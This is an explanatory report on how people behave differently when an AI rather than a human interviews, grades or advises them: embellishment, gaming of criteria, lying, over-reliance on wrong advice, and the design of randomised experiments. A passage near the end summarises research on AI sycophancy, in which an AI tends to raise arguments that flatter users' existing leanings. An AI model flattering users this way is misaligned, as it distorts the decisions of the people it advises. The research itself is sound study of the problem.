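Most people admitted to making up very little. When Lakhiwal and colleagues repeated the two AI conditions with a bonus of $12 instead of $4, the averages were 1.86 without an explanation and 1.48 with one, both near the bottom of the scale. These averages could mean that many people exaggerated slightly or that a few made up a lot.

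The results held when people applied for real work. The researchers paid people to write a short text about green energy, and 398 of them then interviewed by video for a better job, which paid $50 for two hours. Applicants who expected an AI again admitted to inventing more than those who expected a human, by 0.42 points, and the explanation cut this by 0.33. Independent raters who compared each video with the applicant's writing sample also saw more embellishment in the AI group that received no explanation (3.55 against 2.92 out of 7).

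In *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, Melancon (2026) writes that an analysis of the videos and answers confirmed what applicants reported. The raters' impressions support this. Their scores for 14 signs of credibility, such as specific details, are much weaker evidence, because each interview's total had a correlation of only −0.13 with how much applicants admitted inventing.

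The AI did not penalise embellishment. In the first experiment, it gave the unexplained AI group, which had embellished most, an average of 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for each of the other groups. By contrast, human raters in the study with the real job rated the unexplained AI group's performance 0.41 standard deviations below the human group's. However, adding a human reviewer is not a reliable fix, because raters who could see the AI's score relied on it and discounted their own judgement.

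This AI could not have detected an invented story because it estimated traits such as politeness and trustworthiness from facial expressions. The unexplained-AI group showed more of a pattern combining happy and sad expressions, which may be why it scored higher. A language model that reads the transcript might detect some invented stories or might score them higher for their detail, so an employer would have to test its own system.

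In an earlier experiment, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020, *Is anybody listening?*) found the opposite effect, with applicants presenting themselves less deceptively when interviews were evaluated automatically. Goergen and colleagues also cite interview research in which faking rose or fell depending on the AI's interface. Applicants may invent stories when they think the AI will be fooled, and not bother when they think a good story won't affect its assessment. Employers can therefore expect embellishment to change when an AI takes over, but they can't be sure whether it will rise or fall.

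### Whether explaining the criteria invites gaming

Most companies keep their algorithms secret. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reason, that users who know the criteria may game them and make the algorithm less accurate. Lakhiwal and colleagues' result is evidence against this concern, at least for a single interview.

According to Melancon, applicants in the explained group learned that the AI would analyze their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. They scored the same as applicants who expected a human and lower than those who had to guess the AI's criteria, which suggests that the explanation did not help them game the system. A more detailed explanation had much the same effect on how much people admitted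 to making up. Explaining the criteria made no detectable difference when the evaluator was human, perhaps because applicants already have a fair idea of what human interviewers look for.

Keeping the criteria secret also gives applicants who guess them well an advantage unrelated to the job, which the objection doesn't account for. Applicants who don't know the criteria still tailor their answers, but to their own guesses.

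The experiments did not test how well applicants can learn to tailor their answers over time, which is probably what worries companies most. Applicants had 90 seconds to prepare each answer and could not practise with the system. In real life they can hire coaches and share tips, and someone who knows that an AI counts keywords can learn which ones to use.

People also tailor their answers to explanations of what the AI values. Participants who had considered why an algorithm might value intuition then presented themselves as more intuitive. If an employer announces that its AI looks for teamwork, applicants will probably tell more stories about teamwork and exaggerate some of them.

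Whether transparency helps therefore depends largely on how easy the criteria are to fake. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that transparency can benefit a company under a broad set of conditions, and that it can sometimes make the algorithm predict better. This makes sense if the best way to score well is to have the skill being tested. A company loses little by telling programmers that they will have to fix a faulty program, but it may lose a lot by telling them which words earn points. Lakhiwal and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Klehe and colleagues, in which telling applicants what a structured interview with a human measured improved their performance without making the interview a worse predictor.

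In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), Goergen and colleagues recommend "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates, along with regular checks on whether candidates are starting to sound alike. A more cautious policy would be to truthfully describe the qualities the AI assesses but withhold the exact cues and their weights. The explanation in Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiment named some cues, so the experiment doesn't show that withholding them is necessary.

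### Longer work for an AI grader

People can easily change how they describe themselves. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether an AI assessor also changes how people do a paid task. They had 208 online workers write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The instructions said captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and the best 30% for each photograph earned a dollar. The researchers told workers at random that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge their captions.

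Captions for ChatGPT were about 10% longer (251 characters against 229), and workers wrote them faster (85 seconds against 94). Workers also pasted text about twice as often (in 20.1% of captions against 10.4%). The researchers treated pasting as a sign of outside help, for instance from a chatbot.

It is less clear that the captions were worse. Both ChatGPT and a group of graduate students graded every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT (6.05 against 6.32), but the students gave them slightly higher grades (5.07 against 4.97). After Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the students rated the captions written for ChatGPT lower, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations.

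The adjustment matters because the students gave longer captions higher scores, by about one point per 100 characters. The extra 22 characters would have added about 0.2 points and hidden a small drop in quality. But workers wrote longer captions because of the AI assessor, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. An employer who values detail might reasonably prefer the longer captions.

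Almog and colleagues suggest that the workers expected humans to prefer shorter, more polished captions. If so, they were wrong about length, because an extra 100 characters raised the grades that students gave about twice as much as those ChatGPT gave. Gaming may not be the whole explanation, since workers writing for ChatGPT may also have cared less about their score. Workers said that a high score made them happier when it came from a human (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5).

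The difference in pasting between the groups depends on fairly few people. Twenty-six workers pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they submitted about three-quarters of all pasted captions. The difference is roughly 200 captions, which ten such workers could account for.

### Lying to a machine for money

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) measured lying more directly, in two experiments with 848 people. In the first, participants tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs for each success they reported. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest reports should average 50% successes. If r is the reported success rate, the share of failures that people reported as successes is therefore (r − 0.5) / 0.5.

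| Participants reported to | Reported successes | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice call | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| A person, by text chat | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| An automated voice system | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| An online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

The automated system used recordings of the experimenters' voices, so a human voice alone did not make people much more honest. A University of Michigan summary gives the rates as 9% for a person and 22% for a machine, probably because it combines the two human channels into one figure and the two automated channels into another.

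Participants were almost three times as likely to report eight or more successes to a machine as to a person, but about equally likely to report six or seven. This suggests that they worried about looking dishonest to a person, since very high scores are the most suspicious. People may admit embarrassing habits to a machine because they fear judgement less, but this can also make them readier to lie to it for profit.

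In the second experiment, participants first reported one round of coin tosses under identical conditions, then chose between a call and an online form for another round. They split almost evenly, but were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had reported in the first round. Because of this selection effect, an insurer that lets customers choose between a chatbot and a person may receive more of its dishonest claims through the chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't encourage lying.

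Maréchal and colleagues collected the data for their first experiment in 2013 and 2014, and neither machine could react to what people reported. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or an animated figure than when alone if it signalled awareness of the situation, even when it could not intervene. A chatbot that comments on an unlikely claim might encourage more honesty than a form does. Evaluators would still have to compare it with a human who could do the same.

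### Changing one's choices to teach an AI

People also change their behaviour when they think an AI will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and some were told that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

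*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing this after the researchers told them their choices no longer counted as training.

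Participants gave up money instead of trying to earn more, so this is not gaming in the usual sense. It still matters to evaluations that use conversation records. If a notice tells customers that their chats may train the system, some may complain more firmly or explain themselves more carefully to teach it. Those conversations would be a poor guide to how customers behave without the notice. Because the effect persisted, removing the notice might not restore the old behaviour at once, although the experiments tested only decisions about small sums.

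### Damage to averages, rankings and meaning

These behaviours can affect an evaluation's average score, the ranking of the people it assesses, and the link between an answer and the trait it is supposed to measure.

If every applicant scored a quarter of a point higher when assessed by an AI, the average would rise but the applicants' ranking would stay the same. With the old pass mark, too many would get through, but raising it by a quarter of a point would fix that.

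People don't all change by the same amount. Among participants who faced both a human and an AI in the study by Goergen and colleagues, analytical scores averaged 0.48 points higher with the AI. The reported statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, although some of that variation is inconsistency between sessions. In the representative American sample, the effect was stronger among younger people and not detectable above the age of about 62. Switching to an AI assessor could therefore move younger applicants ahead of older ones on this measure even if both groups work the same way.

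The link between an answer and the trait it is meant to measure weakens when the answer also depends on something else, such as how well applicants guess the criteria or how willing they are to lie. This can happen even if no applicant overtakes another in the ranking. If good and mediocre applicants all claim the highest level of experience, the claim no longer distinguishes them. A new pass mark can't restore that distinction, and evaluators have to estimate how much the link has weakened before they correct the scores.

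The table gives the likely damage from each behaviour. The effects on averages come from the experiments, while most of those on rankings and meaning are inferences.

| Behaviour | Average | Ranking | Link between answer and trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting oneself as analytical | Up by 0.25 to 0.5 points out of 7 | Favours people who adjust most | Weaker, because answers also reflect beliefs about AI |
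| Embellishing in an interview | AI score up by 4.5 points out of 100 | Honest applicants may lose places | Badly damaged, because AI scores rise while human ratings fall |
| Writing more for an AI grader | Length up by about 10% | May favour people who paste in text | Length is a poorer sign of quality |
| Lying for money | Reported successes up by about 8 percentage points | Moves liars towards the top | Very high reports are less believable |
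| Teaching an AI to be fair | More refusals of unfair offers | Unknown | Choices also reflect what people want the AI to learn |

An organisation that monitors only its average score can miss most of these changes in behaviour. In the caption experiment, the graduate students' average grades differed by 0.1 points out of 9 between the two groups, although one group pasted in text twice as often as the other.

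## How far people rely on what an AI says

Many conversations give people something to act on, such as a diagnosis, a tax rule or the terms of a refund. An evaluation that scores only the words counts the errors, but the harm an error does also depends on whether the listener catches it, perhaps because it contradicts something they know. A pass mark based on experience with human advisers therefore relies on people catching an AI's errors as often as they caught a person's.

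Suppose a charity's debt advisers are wrong 5% of the time and clients catch 40% of the errors. Clients then act on wrong advice in 3% of cases (0.05 × 0.60). An AI that is also wrong 5% of the time gets the same accuracy score, but if clients catch only 20% of its errors, they act on wrong advice in 4% of cases (0.05 × 0.80).

If e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that listeners catch, people act on wrong advice in a share e(1 − c) of cases. Suppose this share is 3% for human advisers, and listeners catch 20% of the AI's errors. To do no more harm than the human advisers, the AI would need an error rate of 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%, which is a quarter lower than the human advisers' 5%.

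Relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants is called over-trust. People can also under-trust an adviser and ignore good advice. Researchers have found that people do both with machines.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older research, most of which used simple computer advice such as a number. In some experiments people trusted a computer less than was rational, which became known as "algorithm aversion" after work by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. In others they trusted it too much, which Logg and colleagues called "algorithm appreciation" in 2019.

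*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile these findings by pooling earlier studies. MIT Sloan reports that it covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not have to be tailored to them, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they tended to prefer a human. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people. It finds an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the subject area and with what researchers called the AI.

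Clients of a clinic or a debt charity want advice about their own case, so they will probably be somewhat averse to getting it from an AI. But these studies mostly compared people's preferences, and someone who would rather ask a human may still follow the AI's advice.

### The same advice under different labels

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient received health advice. The researchers attributed the same advice to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). The gap was narrower when participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice (3.36 out of 4 for the nurse, 3.20 and 3.22 for the AIs).

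The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants who read correct but surprising advice, for example that a patient with chest discomfort probably had acid reflux, rated its credibility at 3.12, compared with 3.46 for advice that matched common expectations. The difference was about the same for all three advisers, so people may reject some good advice whoever gives it.

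*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar result. Participants rated medical advice as 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but just as easy to understand. Telling them that a human had worked with the AI did not improve the ratings.

The label seems to have less effect on what people do with advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people for a judgement, gave them advice labelled as human or AI, and asked again. People changed their minds by similar amounts under both labels. This fits the pooled studies by Zhou and colleagues, in which people's behaviour showed about the same trust in humans and machines. A lower trust rating is therefore weak evidence that people will catch more of an AI's errors.

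In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). If such people are also more likely to choose a medical chatbot, many of its users may be reluctant to check its advice with a doctor.

### Accepting wrong advice

To judge how much an AI's errors matter, an evaluator needs to know how often people accept wrong advice from an AI and from a human in the same situation. Few experiments measure both. Jones and colleagues measured both with 263 people, who answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the person's answer and was right half the time.

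People accepted 63% of GPT-5's wrong claims and 33% of the human advisers'. They also accepted more of GPT-5's correct claims (78% against 65%). If these rates held in the charity example, an AI replacing advisers who are wrong 5% of the time would need an error rate of about 2.6% for listeners to accept the same number of wrong claims.

That figure doesn't apply directly to a real service. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, and a professional might have been more persuasive. The researchers also told every adviser to persuade, whether or not the claim was true.

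The difference seems to come more from the AI's replies than from the label. The researchers called every partner "an advisor". Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a person could not tell, and 53% thought their partner was an AI. This belief made no detectable difference to how often the human persuaded them. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors'.

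Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. An AI that held a conversation persuaded people to give up a correct answer 42% of the time, while a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" giving the same wrong answer did so 17% of the time.

In that experiment, people learned which assistants to ignore only when the researchers told them the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, 21% of people accepted a wrong answer from an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 67% from one that had always been right until then. Without feedback, the rates were 48% for the assistant that had been wrong and 38% for the one that had been right, a difference that could be due to chance. Clients of a debt charity may not find out for months, if ever, whether the advice was sound, so the charity can't count on them to get better at catching errors.

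Other experiments show how readily people accept an AI's errors but don't include a human adviser for comparison. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly set to answer some of them wrongly. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

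A 20-cent bonus for correct answers, together with immediate feedback, raised the share of wrong AI advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*.

Access to an AI can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but almost none did when they had access to an AI, even though its advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, participants with the AI were correct about a third as often as those without it, so some must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own.

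### Inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Physicians sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. About 100 people then rated a selection of the answers without knowing who had written them.

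| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the accurate ones or the answers from doctors. In a separate experiment, labels saying who wrote an answer made little difference. Labeling the writer as a doctor made the accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy but had no detectable effect on the inaccurate ones.

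The study is good evidence that people struggle to spot a poor medical answer, but weaker evidence that they over-trust AI in particular. The researchers didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so the study can't show whether people would have caught more of the doctors' errors than of the AI's. Participants also only imagined being the patient.

The answers classed as inaccurate may not all have been bad. They included answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" accurate, and those physicians knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower than the doctors', while another group who didn't know rated the two about equally. The groups had only three and six members, but anyone who uses expert ratings to decide which answers are correct should hide the source from the experts.

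GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models. Better models make fewer errors, which lowers e in the formula. The share of the remaining errors that people catch could be larger or smaller, though fluent, detailed answers may make errors harder to notice.

### Empathy and support from an AI

People may come away from a support service with comfort instead of advice, and being told whether they are hearing from a human or an AI has a clearer effect on comfort. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people. They found that AI-generated messages seemed more empathic, supportive and authentic to people who thought a human had written them, and that people felt less empathy and support if they suspected that an AI had helped the human.

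An AI's replies can make up for the disadvantage of being labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt more heard when they believed a human had replied, but generally found the AI's replies more supportive. When the replies were labeled accurately, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human.

When people can choose who replies to them, ratings of human and AI replies are harder to compare. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between a human's reply and an AI's. They chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Because they rated only the replies they had chosen, the AI's ratings came disproportionately from people willing to pick it.

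Shi and colleagues separated people's choice of listener from their experience with one. Participants first chose between an AI and a human listener, and the researchers then assigned them to one or the other at random. The analysis covers 944 people, who each had a five-minute text conversation and knew whether their partner was an AI or a human.

Among people who wanted an AI partner, those assigned one rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher and their own satisfaction 1.22 points higher than those assigned a human. Among people who wanted a human, those assigned the AI were somewhat more satisfied but did not find it significantly more empathic. The human partners were untrained strangers, so a counsellor might have done better.

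Ratings from people who chose a support chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how other patients would rate it. The group that chooses it can also change. Of the people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred regardless of which partner they had originally wanted.

### Why ratings of a transcript can mislead

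Many evaluations rely on people or language models to read and rate finished conversations. These raters don't share the participant's expectations, knowledge or reasons for talking. Shi and colleagues had a language model rate from the transcripts how empathic the AI had been in each conversation. The ratings did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and those who had wanted a human, although the first group experienced much more empathy.

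Raters may also notice a fault but misjudge its effect on the listener. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or giving to others. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with an AI and others decided without one.

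The AI was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the conversations would push people further in the direction they were leaning. The conversations instead brought people with opposing views closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

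The likely explanation is that the AI also supplied useful information, which outweighed the flattery. But when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, people's choices were no longer detectably closer together than without a conversation. A rater who rightly marked down the flattery would still have been wrong to infer that the conversation made decisions worse. The experiment compared the AI with having no adviser, so it doesn't show whether a human would have helped more.

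High helpfulness ratings are also poor evidence that an AI's replies don't reinforce a person's own interpretation of a situation. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), ordinary readers gave similar helpfulness ratings to quite different emotional-support replies. Some of these replies reinforced the person's interpretation, and readers found this hard to identify even when asked to look for it.

### Measuring reliance

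*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Evaluators should report the two rates separately, because a single figure for how often people follow an AI can't show whether they follow it at the right times.

The most direct method is to ask people for their own decision first, then give them the AI's advice and ask for a final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which the first decision disagreed with the AI, because a switch to the AI's answer is visible only in those cases. It calculates how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The calculation leaves out people who were already wrong and then received the same wrong advice. They still act on a bad answer, so an evaluator who wants to estimate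 harm should count them separately.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may itself make them think harder. The alternative is to compare people who receive advice with a similar group who don't. Suppose 60% of people without advice disagree with the AI's recommendation on a case, but only 24% of those who have seen it disagree. Disagreement is 36 percentage points lower with advice, which is 60% of the original 60 points, so the acceptance rate is 60%.

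The last column of the table gives the difference between the two rates, a simple measure of how well people distinguish right advice from wrong. The studies used different tasks and ways of counting, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and adviser | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, human | 65% | 33% | 32 |
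| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Shaw and Nave, chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), first interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, another interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people seem to have been worse at telling right advice from wrong when it came from GPT-5 than when it came from human advisers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The last two rows compare ways of presenting an AI's advice. The second interface made people follow the AI more but made them almost no better at telling good advice from bad. Because this AI was right 75% of the time, following it more would have raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 67%, assuming that everyone who rejected wrong advice then decided correctly. With an AI that was right only 40% of the time,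 the same change would have slightly lowered that share.

Which rate matters more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the charity example, 1,000 pieces of advice include 50 that are wrong and 950 that are right. Clients act on 10 more wrong answers from the AI than from the human advisers. If they also reject 10% of the AI's right answers and 20% of the human advisers', they act on 95 more right answers from the AI. The AI then does more harm overall only if following a wrong answer is more than 9.5 times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

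AI errors in ordinary use are often too rare to measure precisely what share of them people catch. With 50 errors, an estimate of 20% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Researchers therefore plant errors, but people who discover several become more suspicious. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. When the assistant was wrong half the time, its persuasiveness fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations. It is safer to plant one error per participant and reveal it only after the final decision, and to use invented cases wherever someone could otherwise act on the wrong advice.

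## Measuring the change with a randomised experiment

Published experiments can suggest how people's behaviour will change, but they involved other people, other AI systems and often other tasks. The owner of an evaluation can measure the change directly by randomly assigning people to an AI or a human and comparing what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from how the groups were treated.

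### Setting up the experiment

The experiment should measure the behaviour that the evaluation depends on, which for a triage rule is whether a report mentions the facts the rule uses. A more convenient measure, such as the total amount of text, can mislead. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a text-chat interview with an AI or a human and analysed 41 interviews. The AI collected 65% more text per interview because it asked 31 questions on average, while the humans asked 14. But individual answers to the AI were about 25% shorter (112 characters against 150), although that difference could be due to chance. A researcher who had not chosen a measure beforehand could have reported either that people said more to the AI or that they said less.

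A computer should randomly assign each person individually to the AI or a human. If a clinic used its chatbot at night and its nurses by day, it would also be comparing night-time patients with daytime ones. Guven and colleagues avoided this by running both AI and human interviews in each time slot.

Both groups should also answer the same questions through the same channel. The students all used the same chat window, and the interviewers followed the same guide from an adjacent room. The groups still differed in speed, because the humans took about 39 seconds to write each question and the AI took 3. If the real service will reply in three seconds, the experiment should keep that speed, since people will respond to it too. An experiment that tests only the label's effect should make both groups wait equally long.

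Having several human partners also helps. Guven and colleagues had only two interviewers, so one interviewer's habit, such as asking few follow-up questions, could look like a difference between humans and AI.

The organisation should record every refusal, whether someone declines to start, skips a question, breaks off or asks for a human. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that they may have tired of its follow-up questions.

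Finally, the analysis should count everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, even if they refused to take part. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose a clinic assigns 1,000 urgent patients to a nurse and 1,000 to an AI, and 800 of the first group mention a warning sign. In the AI group, 100 hang up and 740 of the other 900 mention the sign. Among patients who stayed, the AI seems slightly better (82% against 80%). But only 74% of all the patients assigned to the AI mentioned the sign, and the triage rule has no information from the 100 who hung up.

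Some outcomes have no obvious value for a person who refuses. Guven and colleagues left skipped questions out of their averages, then recalculated the averages with skipped questions counted as answers of zero length. The AI's average fell only from 112 to 108 characters. Where refusals are more common, the analyst can try the most and least favourable values and see whether the conclusion changes. The same applies to applicants who drop out of recorded interviews.

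Technical failures need similar care. On the first day, Guven and colleagues' AI repeated questions and once wrote long irrelevant passages. They discarded that day's four AI interviews and kept the four human ones, but also checked that leaving out the whole day did not change their conclusions. Discarding failures is reasonable while a system is being built, but once it is in use, a company that leaves out crashes is measuring a more reliable AI than its customers will get.

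### Why the channel has to stay the same

The difference between speaking and typing can easily hide the effect of talking to an AI instead of a person. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke to an AI, typed to it or could do either. Spoken interviews contained 236% more words than typed ones but covered only 28% more themes.

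Suppose a clinic's patients used to describe their symptoms to a nurse by telephone, and now type them to a chatbot. If they spoke 168 words on average, typing alone could reduce that to about 50. A further 10% reduction because the reader is an AI would be about 5 words. If the clinic compared its old calls with its new chats, it would conclude that people tell an AI very little, although most of the difference would come from typing.

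The channel can change the content of answers as well as their length. *Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026) describes a 2024 British survey of working life conducted both face to face and online. In face-to-face interviews, 14% of people said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. A survey firm that replaced its visiting interviewers with an online AI might attribute such a difference to the AI, even though here a plain web form produced it.

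If an organisation plans to change the channel and the partner together, it can test both changes in one experiment. Schober and colleagues' smartphone survey did this, so it could separate the effect of the automated interviewer from the effect of texting.

### Four experimental designs

An experiment can change what people believe about their partner, who actually replies, or both. It can also let some people choose.

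| Design | What differs between groups | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the label | What people believe about the partner | The label effect, for one source of replies |
| Replacing the partner | The actual partner, truthfully labelled | The label and reply effects combined |
| Crossing label and partner | Both, in all four combinations | The label effect, the reply effect and whether each depends on the other |
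| Adding a choice group | Whether people can choose their partner | The selection effect, when compared with people assigned to the AI |

In their experiment on symptom reports, Reis and colleagues changed only the label. This design suits written submissions particularly well because nobody has to reply while the participant is writing.

Replacing the partner gives the most useful figure for an organisation deciding whether to introduce an AI, because a launch would change both the label and the replies. If the human group continues after the launch, it can also serve as a parallel run for correcting scores. However, the result doesn't show why behaviour changed. Patients might leave out symptoms because the chatbot asks vague questions, which the clinic can rewrite, or because they dislike writing to a machine, in which case better questions may help less.

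In a choice group, people pick their own listener. Comparing them with people assigned to the AI measures the selection effect only if being allowed to choose doesn't itself change how people behave. Shi and colleagues avoided this assumption by asking everyone which listener they preferred before assigning one at random.

### Separating the label from the replies

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) independently varied the label and the actual source of the replies in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In the experiment, 334 students in Germany each exchanged written answers to eight personal questions with a partner, including one about their most treasured memory. The students then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

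Real students wrote half of the partners' answers, and PaLM 2, an older Google language model that had invented six student characters, wrote the other half. The table gives the average closeness in each group. Kleinert and colleagues report the averages for people who were told their partner was human. The other two are approximations calculated from the overall averages.

| Who wrote the replies | Told "human" | Told "AI" | Label effect |
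|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.85 | about 3.7 | about −0.15 |
| An AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 | about −0.75 |
| Reply effect | +0.63 | about 0 | |

Averaged over human and AI replies, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI's replies created more closeness than the humans' when people thought a human had written them, but this advantage seems to have disappeared when people thought an AI had written them. An experiment with only the human label would have found the AI better at creating closeness, but that result would be of little use to a service that has to label its AI.

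The evidence that the label matters more for AI replies is weak. The two label effects differ by about 0.6 points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.4 to 0.2, so they may be equal. Interactions like this are hard to detect because each label effect comes from only half the participants, and the difference combines the uncertainty of both. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average label effect requires four times as many people.

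The label also made people write about 8% less, but it did not detectably change the share of their words about themselves, emotions or other people. Kleinert and colleagues used this share to measure disclosure. The label would therefore affect an evaluation that counts words more than one that depends on this share.

The partners' replies were all written in advance and did not respond to what the participant said. This kept the replies identical under both labels, which is impossible in a free conversation. But it also meant the experiment could not measure any benefit or harm from follow-up questions, which may be the most important part of the reply effect in an interview.

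Kleinert and colleagues also excluded some people after assignment, mostly for failing an attention check. They removed 37 of the 359 people recruited to talk to a supposed human, including six who doubted that the conversation was live, and 9 of the 179 recruited to talk to a supposed AI. Removing a larger share of one group than the other can make the groups less alike, so results with everyone included would have been useful.

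### Replacing recruiters in a hiring process

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which varied who interviewed applicants for real jobs. A recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for customer service work between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones: 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The trial's public registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), describes the same three groups and is dated the day before the first applications.

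The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience and career goals. The AI interviewed applicants by telephone and told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language test and an analytical test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results before deciding whether to offer a job.

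| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

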